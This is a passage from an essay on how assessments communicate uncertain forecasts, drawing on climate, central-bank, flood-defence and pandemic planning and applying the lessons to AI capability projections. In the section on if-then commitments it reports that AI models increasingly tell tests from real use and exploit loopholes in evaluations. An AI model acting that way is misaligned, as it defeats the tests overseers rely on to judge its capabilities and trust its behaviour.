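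Giving both the best and worst cases with a prediction's central figure raised the share of people reporting high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points over giving the central figure alone, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Adding only the worst case did not produce this gain. A report that gives a central projection and only a fast scenario resembles the worst-case version, which is a reason to include a slow scenario as well.

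Half of the participants then read a further statement that storm surge could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways. Among them, high trust fell to 4.9 points below the level for the central figure alone. Howe explains in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that these readers also learned that warming would make storms more intense and carry seawater further inland. The experiment therefore can't show whether the worse news or the unquantified risk reduced trust.

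The result is awkward for assessments because the outcomes that matter most are often ones nobody can quantify. Leaving them out could protect a team's reputation, but an engineer planning a sea wall needs to know about them. The study measured trust and acceptance of the message, not whether readers would prepare better. Losing a few points of trust seems acceptable for a warning that turns out to matter.

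### What policymakers did with a forecast

Almost all of these participants were members of the public or students. Ho and colleagues also studied 34 Canadian and 27 British intelligence analysts and found that definitions based on analysts' own usage worked better than the official ones. But analysts write assessments more often than they act on them.

In *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (2017), Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, more than half of them active negotiators, how likely various amounts of warming by 2100 were. The policymakers then saw climate models' forecasts for one path of emissions and gave new probabilities for that path. The researchers put the same questions to 140 European business students.

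Only 19% of the policymakers adopted the forecast almost exactly, compared with 25% of the students. Most of the others moved towards it but stayed closer to their first answers, and 18% did not change their answers. The students started from similar beliefs but moved further towards the forecast. Active negotiators ended up further from it than other policymakers, perhaps because they were wary of contradicting their country's position. Showing every model's result as a separate dot helped policymakers move towards the forecast, except in their estimates for warming above 4 °C, the most extreme outcome included. It made no significant difference to the students, so we can't assume that a format will affect ministers the same way it affects students.

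Even this group had trouble with probabilities. Only 18% gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, and the researchers had to rescale the other answers.

Bosetti and colleagues call policymakers' reluctance to change their beliefs "anchoring", but the anchor was the policymakers' own earlier beliefs. Some of that reluctance may also have been reasonable, since people who know about disputes over climate models have reason to give them less than full weight. The experiment doesn't show whether a report's central projection keeps readers too close to the trend, and none of the other experiments measured that directly. Howe and colleagues compared a central figure with and without extremes, but they measured trust and acceptance, not how much sea-level rise readers then expected. Dieckmann and colleagues' finding about best estimates is consistent with anchoring, but readers who picture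 a bell curve are often right.

A direct test would be easy to design. Two groups of officials would read the same description of a fast scenario, but only one would also see the central projection. Both groups would then estimate the chance of the fast scenario and choose how much to spend preparing for it. If the group that saw the central projection gave lower estimates, the projection would be the cause.

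These findings may not apply to AI, because the experiments on wording, ranges and trust mostly used climate statements, about which many people already have settled opinions. Readers may have weaker expectations about AI task lengths, which could make them more sensitive to wording, or much stronger fears, which could outweigh the effect of wording.

### One scenario, five wordings

As an illustration, a team might give the 40-hour scenario defined earlier a 10% chance of happening by 30 June 2027.

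| Wording | Probability readers will probably infer | Where attention will probably go | How well the evidence fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely that…" | 19–33% | Reasons it won't happen | Tested directly, on climate statements |
| "There is a small chance that…" | 15–19% | More towards reasons it could happen | Tested mainly as "small probability" and "small possibility" |
| "There is a 10% chance that…" | About 10% | Reasons it could happen | Tested as "10–33% probability" |
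| "There is a 1 in 10 chance that…" | About 10% | Probably the same as for 10% | Inferred from the results for percentages |
| "There is a small chance (10%) that…" | Close to 10% | Reasons it could happen | Numbers tested beside IPCC terms, not beside this phrase |

"Unlikely" does badly in both respects, since readers overestimate the chance and then think about why the event won't happen. The minister in the earlier example can spend £10 million to prevent £100 million of damage, which pays off on average if the chance of damage is above 10%. A minister who reads "unlikely" as 24% should therefore buy the precaution, but the landslide game suggests that the word makes people less willing to act.

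The phrase "a small chance" draws attention to the scenario, but readers still overestimate its probability. They may overestimate it more when the outcome is severe. *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture* cites earlier research showing that readers tend to attach larger probabilities to the same phrase when the outcome is serious. If some ministers read "a small chance" as 8% and others as 25%, they will disagree about the precaution without realizing that they interpreted the phrase differently.

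Writing "10%" removes that confusion, but the figure looks more exact than it is, especially if it comes from a handful of forecasters. "1 in 10" has the same weakness, and readers may also wonder "10 of what?" For a drug, the answer is 10 patients, but June 2027 will happen only once, so a forecast about it has no similar group to count.

The combined wording has the best support, though no single experiment tested all its parts together. If the forecasters' estimates ran from 5% to 20%, the team could add that range and write: "There is a small chance, about 10% (forecasters' estimates range from 5% to 20%), that by 30 June 2027 at least one AI system will complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours." The minister can then see that the case for the £10 million precaution depends on which forecasters are right.

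## Placing the scenario in the summary and the figures

Readers can miss a well-worded fast scenario if it appears deep in a long report. Kopp and colleagues, all of whom have worked on IPCC reports, argue that figures and tables attract more attention than the text while authors draft a report, while governments approve it and when people present it afterwards. Regional planners then reuse those figures and tables in their own guidance, simplifying them further each time, so a warning that appears only in the text can be lost.

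Sea level projections show how much placement matters. The IPCC projected the rise to about 2100 in its 2007, 2013 and 2021 reports, and each time it put the uncertainty about ice sheets in a different place.

### A column heading, a note and a dashed line

The table of projections in the IPCC's 2007 summary gives a range of 0.26–0.59 metres of sea-level rise by the 2090s for the highest emissions scenario. The range usually quoted, 0.18–0.59 metres, runs from the bottom of the lowest scenario to the top of the highest. According to the column heading, these figures exclude "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow", which is accurate but gives no idea how much such changes might add.

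On the next page, the authors explained that their projections assumed the extra ice flow seen in 1993–2003 would continue at the same rate. If it grew in step with temperature instead, the upper ends of the ranges would rise by 0.1 to 0.2 metres. The authors could not exclude larger values and declined to give an upper bound. An engineer who had only the table would therefore prepare for up to 0.59 metres, without knowing that the rise could reach nearly 0.8 metres or more.

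Readers could also mistake the table's sea-level ranges for "likely" ranges, because they stand beside a column of "likely" temperature ranges. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) explains that the sea-level ranges show the spread of model results, and that its authors could not judge how likely they were, as they had for temperature, partly because sea-level records are shorter. In the table, only the phrase "model-based" hinted at this difference.

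*Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from the Norwegian environmental information centre GRID-Arendal, illustrates what the IPCC had put into words. A dark blue bar shows the model range, and a light blue extension shows the possible extra contribution from ice. The extension makes visible what the model range leaves out, but its top edge also implies an upper limit, which the IPCC had refused to give.

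The IPCC's 2013 report gave a likely range for sea level rise by 2100 of 0.52–0.98 metres under very high emissions. (The summary's table shows 0.45–0.82 metres because it averages the years 2081–2100.) The report said that only a collapse of the parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest on ground below sea level could push the rise well above that range. It gave medium confidence that this would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. This caveat appeared in the text and in a note to the table, but the extra rise was not included in the total, so planners who wanted to include it had to guess how many tenths "several" meant.

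The choice of range also affected how cautious the IPCC looked. According to *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), most of the high-emissions projections in individual studies exceed the IPCC's upper estimates. One possible reason is that in 2013 the IPCC reported roughly the 17th to 83rd percentiles and gave no numbers for less likely outcomes, while other researchers published wider ranges. Some of the apparent disagreement about ice may therefore come from how much of the distribution each team reported.

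In 2021, Allan and colleagues put the likely range of sea level rise, 0.63–1.01 metres, in the same paragraph as the warning about 2 metres. They also showed the warning in a summary figure. One panel plots sea level from 1950 to 2100, with a coloured line for each of five emissions scenarios and a dashed curve that rises well above them. The dashed curve marks the 83rd percentile of the very-high-emissions projections that include poorly understood ice-sheet processes, and they note in the caption that it is not part of any likely range.

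The curve is prominent but hard to read correctly. The panel measures sea level from 1900, which adds about 0.16 metres to figures measured from recent decades. The curve therefore ends at about 1.76 metres, while the underlying chapter gives 1.60. On the panel's scale, the likely range for very high emissions would end at about 1.17 metres, but the panel shows shaded ranges only for the low and high scenarios, so readers cannot see how far the dashed curve is above the range for its own scenario.

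The shading also differs in meaning between the figure's panels. It marks the very likely range for temperature, which covers at least 90% of the probability, but only the likely range for sea level, because the distribution could not be estimated beyond that. The caption states this, but a reader who glances between the panels is likely to assume that both bands cover the same probability. The 2007 table had the same weakness.

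The label calls the curve a "low-likelihood, high-impact storyline" that includes ice-sheet instability. Here too, the IPCC's term makes a poorly understood outcome sound improbable. "Poorly understood ice-sheet processes, very high emissions" would be shorter and would not imply that anyone had estimated the probability.

### What planners took from each version

There is little evidence about the 2007 version. Kopp and colleagues suspect that some users planned with only the numbers in the table, but do not measure how many. They also describe users who read further. For instance, the UK's 2009 assessment compared its own high-end scenario with the IPCC's range plus the extra ice flow.

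They came closer to testing the 2013 version by examining five regional assessments that relied on the IPCC's numbers but had no IPCC authors among their writers. The IPCC authors had meant the "likely" range to hold about 66% of the probability, but four of the assessments read it as 90% and one used the standard definition of 66–100%. Four of the five tried to account for extra ice loss from Antarctica, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as its reason. So most of these teams knew about the danger from other sources rather than from the note in the table.

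Five documents are a small sample, but the numerical error is large. An engineer who believes that 0.98 metres is the top of a 90% range expects about a 5% chance of a greater rise, when the authors meant about 17%.

Hirschfeld, Behar and colleagues (2023) received complete answers from 253 coastal planners in 49 countries for *Global survey shows planners use widely varying sea-level rise projections*. The responses date from November 2020 to August 2021, so they mostly reflect the 2013 report and later regional guidance. Of the 143 planners who used one of four standard formats, 53% planned with a single sea-level projection, and only 13% used a set that included a high-end scenario.

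A single sea-level projection can be high. Among planners who gave just one figure for 2100, the median was 0.90 metres, close to the top of the IPCC's 2013 range. But eight places used zero, and one Californian city used 2.03 metres. The next official can't tell from a single number whether it is a middle estimate or already includes a safety margin.

Among the surveyed planners who used a standard format, 16 of 19 in Canada used a single number, while 17 of 58 in the United States included a high-end scenario. Hirschfeld and colleagues think official guidance probably explains the difference. California's guidance names an extreme scenario of 3 metres for 2100, whereas British Columbia, where most of the Canadians worked, recommends planning for 1 metre. The researchers recruited people through personal contacts, and half of the respondents were North American, so the results don't represent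 planners worldwide. The comparison still suggests that planners use an extreme scenario when guidance gives it a row or column in a table.

In 2017, scientists advising California published a table with columns for several percentiles and one for the extreme scenario. When officials wrote the state's guidance a year later, they reused the table and drew boxes around the columns that planners should use. Because the extreme scenario had its own column, they could mark it in the same way as the percentiles. They recommended the 83rd percentile for projects that could tolerate some risk and the extreme scenario for those that could tolerate almost none.

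An early draft of the Maryland scientists' assessment had two tables, one with well-supported projections and one with higher figures from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse. Some authors worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence, so they moved the higher figures into the text below the main table. This helps keep readers from mistaking speculative figures for well-supported ones, but anyone who copies only the table will miss the higher figures.

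In 2021 the IPCC tried to solve both problems with the "low confidence" column in the full chapter and the *Technical Summary*. An online tool that NASA built with the IPCC shows both kinds of projection for individual tide gauges. Kopp and colleagues, who helped design this approach, accept that researchers still have to find out whether it works.

Readers can anchor on the edge of a range as easily as on its middle, so a published extreme can also pull estimates down, as one early response shows. In 2017 the US government's highest scenario was a sea-level rise of 2.5 metres by 2100. After the IPCC's 2021 report, it lowered this to 2.0 metres. That may be a sensible reading of newer science, but the IPCC had not said that 2 metres was the limit. Its dashed curve is the 83rd percentile of its highest projection, so even in that projection about a sixth of the probability lies above the curve.

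### The order of the pages in the AI Safety Report

Bengio and colleagues had less practice to draw on, and they discuss the future of AI in several parts of their 2026 report. In the foreword, Bengio lists changes meant to help policymakers, the first of which is more specific scenarios and forecasts. The next page covers recent developments, including that AI agents can complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The executive summary begins on page 11, and the chapter on capabilities by 2030, which includes both the trend and the four OECD scenarios, begins on page 32.

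The two numbers on the developments page amount to a forecast, although the authors don't present them as one. Task length went from under 10 minutes to 30 in a year, so it doubled at least every seven and a half months, close to the trend in the later chapter. A minister who remembers one thing from the opening pages will probably remember that task length tripled, and can easily extend the trend.

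The executive summary's passage on capabilities gives no such number for the future. Its one sentence on the paths to 2030 treats slower, steady and dramatically faster progress evenly, and names a possible cause for a slowdown (shortages of data or energy) and for an acceleration. The preceding sentences are less even, because they describe current trends as consistent with continued improvement and cite hundreds of billions of dollars of planned data centres.

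The fast scenario does appear in the summary, whereas the 2013 warning about ice didn't appear in the table of projections. But where the chapter describes AI that matches people at cognitive work by 2030, the summary has only an adverb. The summary also doesn't mention that the trend leads to tasks of several days by 2030. However, the trend has a number on the page before, while the fast scenario has none until page 32 or later.

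A number is easier to repeat than a description. An official writing a briefing from the chapter can copy "several days by 2030", but to report the fast scenario they have to summarise a paragraph and explain that it comes without a probability. The two would have been equally easy to copy if the chapter had expressed both in task length, as the OECD had already done in its own paper.

### One path in the UN panel's report

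In its executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study that found the length of certain software tasks agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months. If that trend continues, the panel writes, agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

The two ends of "four to seven months" look more like an older doubling time and a newer one than a margin of error around one rate, which is how most readers will take them. A chart later in the report shows that task length doubled every 6.6 months until about October 2024 and every 4.6 months after that. A reader who assumes the midpoint of 5.5 months will expect task length to grow about 4.5-fold in a year, but at the newer pace it would grow sixfold. "The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to between four and five" would have taken no more words and would have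 told readers that progress had sped up.

The experts' chart clearly shows the acceleration but stops in 2026, so their only projection is the sentence in the summary.

The chapter on AI science describes only one path, in three stages. In the short term, larger models and early agents handle real tasks. In the medium term, networks of agents and AI that can reason about causes emerge. In the long term, agents improve themselves and progress accelerates exponentially. The experts mention that shortages of energy and good data hamper steady progress, but they don't describe a future in which those shortages prevent this path. Their main takeaway for the chapter is that the field will "ultimately" move to self-improving systems.

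This is the reverse of the sea-level problem. The UN experts made the extreme outcome their main scenario and left out the slower one. A government that doubted the long-term stage would have no other scenario in the chapter to plan with, and it might dismiss the short-term stages as well.

The same report has a better example a few pages later. Its chapter on the economy cites forecasts of US productivity growth by 2030 from a large survey of economists, AI researchers and others. The median was about 1.2% a year, rising to 1.9–2.0% in a scenario of rapid AI progress. The chapter also cites estimates from other researchers that range from under 1% of extra productivity over a decade to a tenfold rise in output with sharply lower wages. In two sentences, the reader gets a central projection, a fast scenario in the same unit and a sense of how much experts disagree. The executive summary includes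 none of these figures.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

Central banks have faced this layout problem more often than climate scientists or AI researchers, because they publish forecasts several times a year. Since 1996 the Bank of England has drawn its inflation forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands that spread out from the latest figure and grow paler towards the edges. Together the bands should contain the outcome nine times in ten.

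In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at about 4%, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank then asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review how it made and explained its forecasts.

In April 2024 Bernanke recommended abolishing the fan charts. He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not explain more directly, and attracted little public attention. He proposed that the Bank publish alternative scenarios alongside the central forecast to show how the economy might depart from it and help people understand the choice of interest rate.

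The argument for scenarios is strongest when the cause of a surprise matters. A fan chart's outer band shows that inflation could be 2 points higher, but not whether the cause would be a gas shortage or a wage spiral, and a central bank might respond to these differently. A sea-level range or a band around an AI trend has the same limitation. The IPCC's dashed curve is more informative than a plain band because its label names a physical cause, ice-sheet instability, though readers must go to the full chapter for the detailed storyline.

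Dropping the bands removes a probability that people can check afterwards, since scenarios usually don't come with one. If the Bank published only scenarios, nobody could check whether inflation fell outside them more often than the Bank expected. An assessment team can use both, with a range for the processes it understands and a scenario for those it doesn't.

The Bank has made more use of scenarios since the review. Its November 2024 report set out three cases for how long inflationary pressure would last and built the main projection on the middle one. In May 2025 it published two scenarios, one with weaker demand and lower inflation and one with more persistent pressure on wages and prices. In November 2025 it redesigned the report to give the central projection less prominence, and its policymakers began to explain their individual views in the minutes.

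Those scenarios departed only modestly from the forecast, by far less than the gap between 4% and 11%. The format has room for a surprising outcome, but someone still has to include one.

### A test for a draft

Before publication, a team can test its layout on a colleague who has not seen the draft. The team gives the colleague the headline statement about the quantity, the first figure that shows it and one table, with captions and notes removed because these are easily lost when someone pastes a chart into a slide. It then asks the colleague what the authors expect, how far things could go beyond that, and whether the authors think the extreme is improbable or don't know how likely it is.

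| Report | Main expectation | Size of the extreme | Improbable or unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC 2007 | Clear from the table | Missing; the heading mentions only an exclusion | Not stated |
| IPCC 2013 | Clear from the table | Missing once the note has gone | Not stated |
| IPCC 2021 | Visible as lines on the chart | Visible as a dashed curve | Label suggests improbable |
| AI Safety Report 2026 | Trend in task length | "Dramatically" | Only "plausible" |
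| UN panel 2026 | Doubling every four to seven months | No separate fast or slow path | Not stated |

The 2021 summary does best, although its only table of projections covers temperature alone. Its headline statement on unlikely outcomes mentions ice-sheet collapse but gives no height for sea-level rise. Without the dashed curve, someone who read only the table, the headline statement and the figure would learn that the ice sheets could collapse but not how much sea level could rise.

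The 40-hour scenario from earlier can serve as a draft that should pass. The headline needs both futures in one unit: "On the trend of the past six years, AI agents would complete three-hour software tasks by June 2027 and 40-hour tasks in 2029. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, 40-hour tasks could arrive by June 2027." The table then gives each path a row, starting from 30 minutes at the end of 2025 and an 80% success rate:

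| Path | Task length, June 2027 | 40-hour tasks arrive | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing | About 2 hours | 2034 | Assumes each doubling takes 30% longer than the last |
| Central projection | About 3 hours | 2029 | Six-year trend, doubling every 7 months |
| Recent pace | About 7.5 hours | 2028 | Doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024 |
| Fast scenario | 40 hours | June 2027 | Assumes AI speeds up AI research; probability not known |

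The last column keeps the weakness of the evidence beside the number, where cropping the notes can't remove it. The Maryland report raised the concern that a table could not do this. The column also makes it harder to treat the four rows as equally likely. The slow row is included because showing only a fast scenario beside the central projection would suggest that every surprise will be in the same direction.

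If the figure uses an ordinary axis, the fast line shoots upwards and flattens the others against the bottom of the chart, which makes the scenario look like the main message. On a logarithmic axis, where each step multiplies the number of hours by the same factor, all the lines are readable, but 3 hours and 40 hours look fairly close together. The logarithmic axis is safer if the team prints the hours at the end of each line, draws the fast line dashed, and writes "if AI greatly speeds up AI research" along it instead of in the caption.

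## Connecting the scenario to decisions

A minister can understand a fast scenario well and still plan only for the central projection because it is more likely. Whether that is sensible depends on how much worse the fast scenario would be and how much a policy could do about it.

### When the tail settles the choice

In an invented example, a government thinks AI has a 25% chance of progressing slowly, a 60% chance of progressing at the expected pace and a 15% chance of progressing fast. If the government does nothing in advance, it expects to lose £0.2 billion in the slow scenario, £1 billion in the expected one and £10 billion in the fast one. Multiplying each loss by its probability, as Rowan Sutton did for climate sensitivity, gives £0.05 billion, £0.6 billion and £1.5 billion, or £2.15 billion in total. The fast scenario accounts for about 70% of that total, despite its 15% probability.

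Suppose the government could spend £1 billion on preparations that would cut the loss in the fast scenario to £2 billion but would not change the losses in the other two scenarios.

| Future | Chance | Total cost if the government waits (£ billion) | Total cost if it prepares (£ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 25% | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Central | 60% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Fast | 15% | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Average, weighted by chance | | 2.15 | 1.95 |

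Preparing is slightly cheaper on average. It costs £1 billion and saves £8 billion in the fast future, so it is worth doing if the chance of that future is above 12.5%. At 10%, waiting would be cheaper by £0.2 billion, and at 20%, preparing would be cheaper by £0.6 billion. The split between the slow and central futures doesn't matter, because preparing costs £1 billion more in both. The minister therefore only needs to judge whether the chance of the fast future is above or below 12.5%.

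A fast scenario may account for a large share of the expected loss, but that does not by itself justify spending money on preparations. If £1 billion of preparations cut the fast loss only from £10 billion to £9.5 billion, they would not be worth it at any probability. If the fast loss were £5 billion and the preparations saved £4 billion of it, the chance of the fast scenario would have to be above 25%. For AI, nobody has a reliable figure for the loss either, so the minister could not calculate the expected loss even with a well-founded probability. Some ministers will also accept a worse average outcome to avoid a disaster, as people do when they insure their houses.

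### London's defences and the "H++" scenario

Flood planners in London have faced a choice like this. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates across the river at Woolwich, protects the city from North Sea storm surges. Its designers expected it to last until 2030. In 2002 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began Thames Estuary 2100, a six-year project to decide what should come next.

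Before asking how high the water might rise, the team worked out the level at which each defence would stop working and the level beyond which Londoners might have to give up parts of the city. Its central scenario added 0.9 metres to extreme water levels by 2100. For a worst case, called "H++", scientists added up the largest plausible rise from every known source and got 4.2 metres. They later lowered this to 2.7 metres after new modelling and a closer look at past climates.

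Building for the first H++ figure would have meant a barrage, a permanent dam across the estuary, to meet an extreme that the project's own scientists soon cut by more than a third. The team used H++ to test its plans instead. It drew several routes through the century, each a series of measures that engineers could extend later. On the first route, the rising water triggers these steps:

| Rise in water level | Next measure |
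|---|---|
| 20–30 cm | Raise the smaller defences around the estuary |
| 60–70 cm | Rotate the barrier's gates further than normal and restore high walls upstream |
| 80–90 cm | Improve the barrier itself and raise the walls downstream |
| Above about 2.3 m | Switch to another route; 4.2 m would require a barrage |

The routes would diverge only after the water had risen by more than 50 centimetres, and switching between them would still be cheap at that point. H++ changed the ranking of the options for the end of the century but not the work the agency needed to do first, so the agency could raise a wall before anyone settled how likely H++ was.

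The team set the date for each decision by estimating when the water would reach a threshold and counting back the years needed to plan and build. It chose ten indicators to monitor, including sea level and surge height, so the agency could bring a decision forward if the water rose faster than expected.

### What the later reviews decided

The first full review kept the approach but brought two deadlines forward. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing the barrier's successor moved from 2050 to 2040. The original plan had favoured either upgrading the barrier or building a new one further downstream at Long Reach. The review found that the costs and benefits of the options were now much closer, so the agency kept all of them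 open and will reassess them by 2030.

The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* currently lists seven options. Until it chooses one, the agency wants to secure land for all of them, which is difficult because demand for land in that part of England is very high. It has also fixed the heights to which engineers must raise the walls. If sea-level projections change, the deadlines may move but the heights will not, so a landowner can plan a wall now without knowing how fast the sea will rise.

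Wear on the barrier adds to the pressure on the timetable. Brand and Haigh explain that the agency needs to keep closures to an average of 50 a year or fewer, to leave time for maintenance. Their simulations of future closures, which include peaks in the tidal cycle, helped to bring the upstream deadline forward. With higher walls upstream, the gates could stay open during more high tides.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060, not in 2070. According to The Greenwich Wire's (2026) summary of the story, the gates are closing more often than planners expected and could close 50 times a year by 2035. A new barrier would cost at least £20 billion and could take 30 years to build. The agency said in its public statement that it was assessing options that include upgrading or replacing the barrier, but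 it did not confirm the dates.

If the 30-year figure is right, a date of 2070 means deciding by 2040, the present deadline. Moving the date to 2060 brings the deadline forward to 2030, and moving it to 2050 brings the deadline forward to 2020, which has already passed. A plan that waits for a threshold works only if planners see it coming at least one lead time ahead. In this case, the gates may wear out before the water rises too high for them to work.

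### What it is worth to keep options open

Buying land and monitoring the river also cost money, and a third policy in the invented example shows when they are worth the money. The government spends £0.2 billion on groundwork now and another £1 billion only if early signs point to the fast future. Because the main work starts late, the loss in the fast future falls to £3 billion instead of £2 billion. The total cost is £0.4 billion in the slow future, £1.2 billion in the central one and £4.2 billion in the fast one.

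The groundwork policy costs £1.45 billion on average, well below waiting or preparing. It is the cheapest of the three if the chance of the fast future is between about 3% and 40%. Two forecasters who put that chance at 8% and 20% would disagree about whether to wait or prepare, but they could both support the groundwork.

The result assumes that the early signs appear in time and never give a false alarm. If the fast future has a 15% chance, laying the groundwork beats preparing now only if the signs come in time in at least 44% of fast futures. A government that chooses the groundwork therefore has to spend some of the money on watching for the signs.

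### The single worst case in pandemic planning

British pandemic planners also took an extreme scenario seriously, but it was their only scenario on the scale of a pandemic. For each type of emergency, officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a challenging but plausible version of events. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, criticises this method at length.

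The 2019 risk assessment contained two scenarios for infectious disease. In one, an influenza pandemic would kill 820,000 people and make half the population ill. In the other, a new disease other than influenza would kill 200 people and make 2,000 ill. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over a thousand times the death toll in the second scenario but well below that in the first.

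Planners had therefore considered a high enough death toll, but only for influenza. They assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic, and that basic contact tracing would control any other disease. The second scenario drew on the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The committee that advised on it had called an event of that size likely, but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. The planners published a figure of 200 deaths for a new disease and no larger scenario. Like the early IPCC reports on Antarctica, they treated an outcome that nobody could assess as if it were improbable.

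The influenza scenario also left out anything the government might do to slow the disease. The Inquiry concluded that planners came to see mass illness and death as inevitable, and prepared to cope with them instead of preventing them. The epidemiologist John Edmunds, an expert witness, attributed this attitude to the scenario. An extreme scenario can anchor people as firmly as a central projection does, and this one led planners to ask how to manage hundreds of thousands of deaths.

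Knowing the worst case did not make ministers act early either. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month", although all four UK governments knew the virus might infect up to 80% of the population. Mark Sedwill, then the country's most senior civil servant, told the Inquiry that the government had thought too much about whether the worst case would occur and too little about what was likely to happen. In effect, ministers had a fast scenario without a central projection.

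Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit responsible for the risk assessments, objected that planning for several pandemics would have taken more staff than the unit had. Staffing is a real constraint, but the number of scenarios matters less than the variety of responses they require. One extra scenario, for a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza, would have raised questions about testing, tracing and isolation that no larger influenza scenario could. The Inquiry also had the benefit of hindsight. It accepts that experts across the Western world rated influenza as the greatest large-scale health threat, and its findings cannot show how many lives better scenarios would have saved.

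The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the four governments stop relying on single worst cases, assess a wider range of scenarios and consider how to prevent each emergency. In January 2025 the UK government agreed that risk planning should not rest on one scenario, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The government's 2022 risk assessment had already added more general pandemic scenarios.

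### The evidence dilemma in AI policy

AI policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Ministers reading news about AI can underestimate fast gains, for instance by judging AI on a system they tried a year ago, or overreact to an impressive result that never carries over into ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report findings that could encourage either mistake. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions in 2025, but still had trouble counting objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, yet in much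 of Africa, Asia and Latin America probably fewer than one person in ten used AI.

Contingency planning limits the harm from either overestimating or underestimating the chance of a fast scenario. A contingency plan specifies which official will act, with what powers and budget, and what event will start the work. The plan costs little if progress stalls. If progress is fast, it saves the weeks a government would otherwise spend arguing about who is responsible, weeks the UK did not have in February 2020.

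### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, an AI developer agrees in advance to take a stated step, such as adding safeguards or delaying release, if its system passes a stated capability threshold. Developers usually make these commitments in documents called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, which describe how they will manage risks as their models improve. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

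The wording of the "if" in an if-then commitment determines whether a company must act when the evidence is uncertain. If a company promises to act once tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, weak tests would let it do nothing. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule the danger out used a much stricter trigger.

A fast scenario also helps in setting a trigger early enough. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and has to be ready when AI can complete 40-hour software tasks. If task length doubles every seven months, as in the Safety Report's central projection, AI will be able to complete tasks of about 12 hours when work on the safeguard has to start. If it doubles every 2.8 months, as in the fast scenario, task length at that point will be only about two hours. With a 12-hour trigger, the safeguard will be late if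 the fast scenario happens, but with a two-hour trigger, it will be ready about 18 months early on the central projection. The minister or the developer can then weigh the drawbacks of being early against the harm of being late.

These commitments are weaker than the triggers on the Thames. A tide gauge gives the same reading whether or not anyone is testing it, whereas Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing. Most of the commitments are also voluntary, so a company can rewrite its own threshold. A few jurisdictions have started to write some of these practices into law.

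### Resilience or plans for a takeoff

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that governments should plan around a fast takeoff. In their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that even if AI methods improve quickly, their effects will spread over decades because organisations and laws change slowly. They want policymakers to build resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. Examples include better cyber defences and more technical expertise in government. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligent AI, such as limiting who may build advanced models, would concentrate power and leave society more fragile.

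People can support resilience without agreeing on the odds. In the invented example, suppose a resilience programme costs £0.15 billion and cuts losses by a quarter in all three futures. Even if the fast future were impossible, the programme would save about £0.19 billion on average, which is more than it costs. But if the fast future happened, the government would still lose £7.5 billion.

People who take a takeoff seriously can reply that AI could become dangerous before it spreads through the whole economy. In "AI 2027", for example, the first major change happens inside one company, where no hospital or regulator can slow it down. Resilience also depends on society surviving the damage well enough to recover, which some feared outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control over AI, would not allow.

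The two sides disagree less about spending than about the future. Both could accept the cheap resilience programme and a plan that starts only when a threshold is passed, but they would still disagree about restrictions that impose heavy burdens now, because those make sense only if a takeoff is fairly likely. Both Princeton researchers contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report includes the fast scenario and a chapter on societal resilience.

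### Thresholds, lead times and signposts

Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they say that governments started the report so that institutions could act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of the risks. For the fast scenario, they give neither severity nor likelihood in a form that a minister could use in a calculation. They could supply much of what the Thames planners used without recommending any policy.

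One item is the threshold at which something stops working. Climate scientists have published such information since 2001 in charts known as "burning embers". *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains that each chart is a set of bars that turn from cool to hot colours as the planet warms, to show where a kind of risk increases. The boundaries are blurred, and the scientists rate their confidence in where each one lies. The charts informed the debate about dangerous warming, but governments chose the temperature goals. An AI assessment could report similar thresholds for the length of task a system can complete. For example, once a system can work for a week without supervision, a manager who checks its work every Friday will catch a mistake up to a week late.

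Choosing which thresholds to report is partly a value judgement, since it implies that the harms tied to them matter more than others. An assessment team can deal with this by asking governments beforehand which of their safeguards they worry about.

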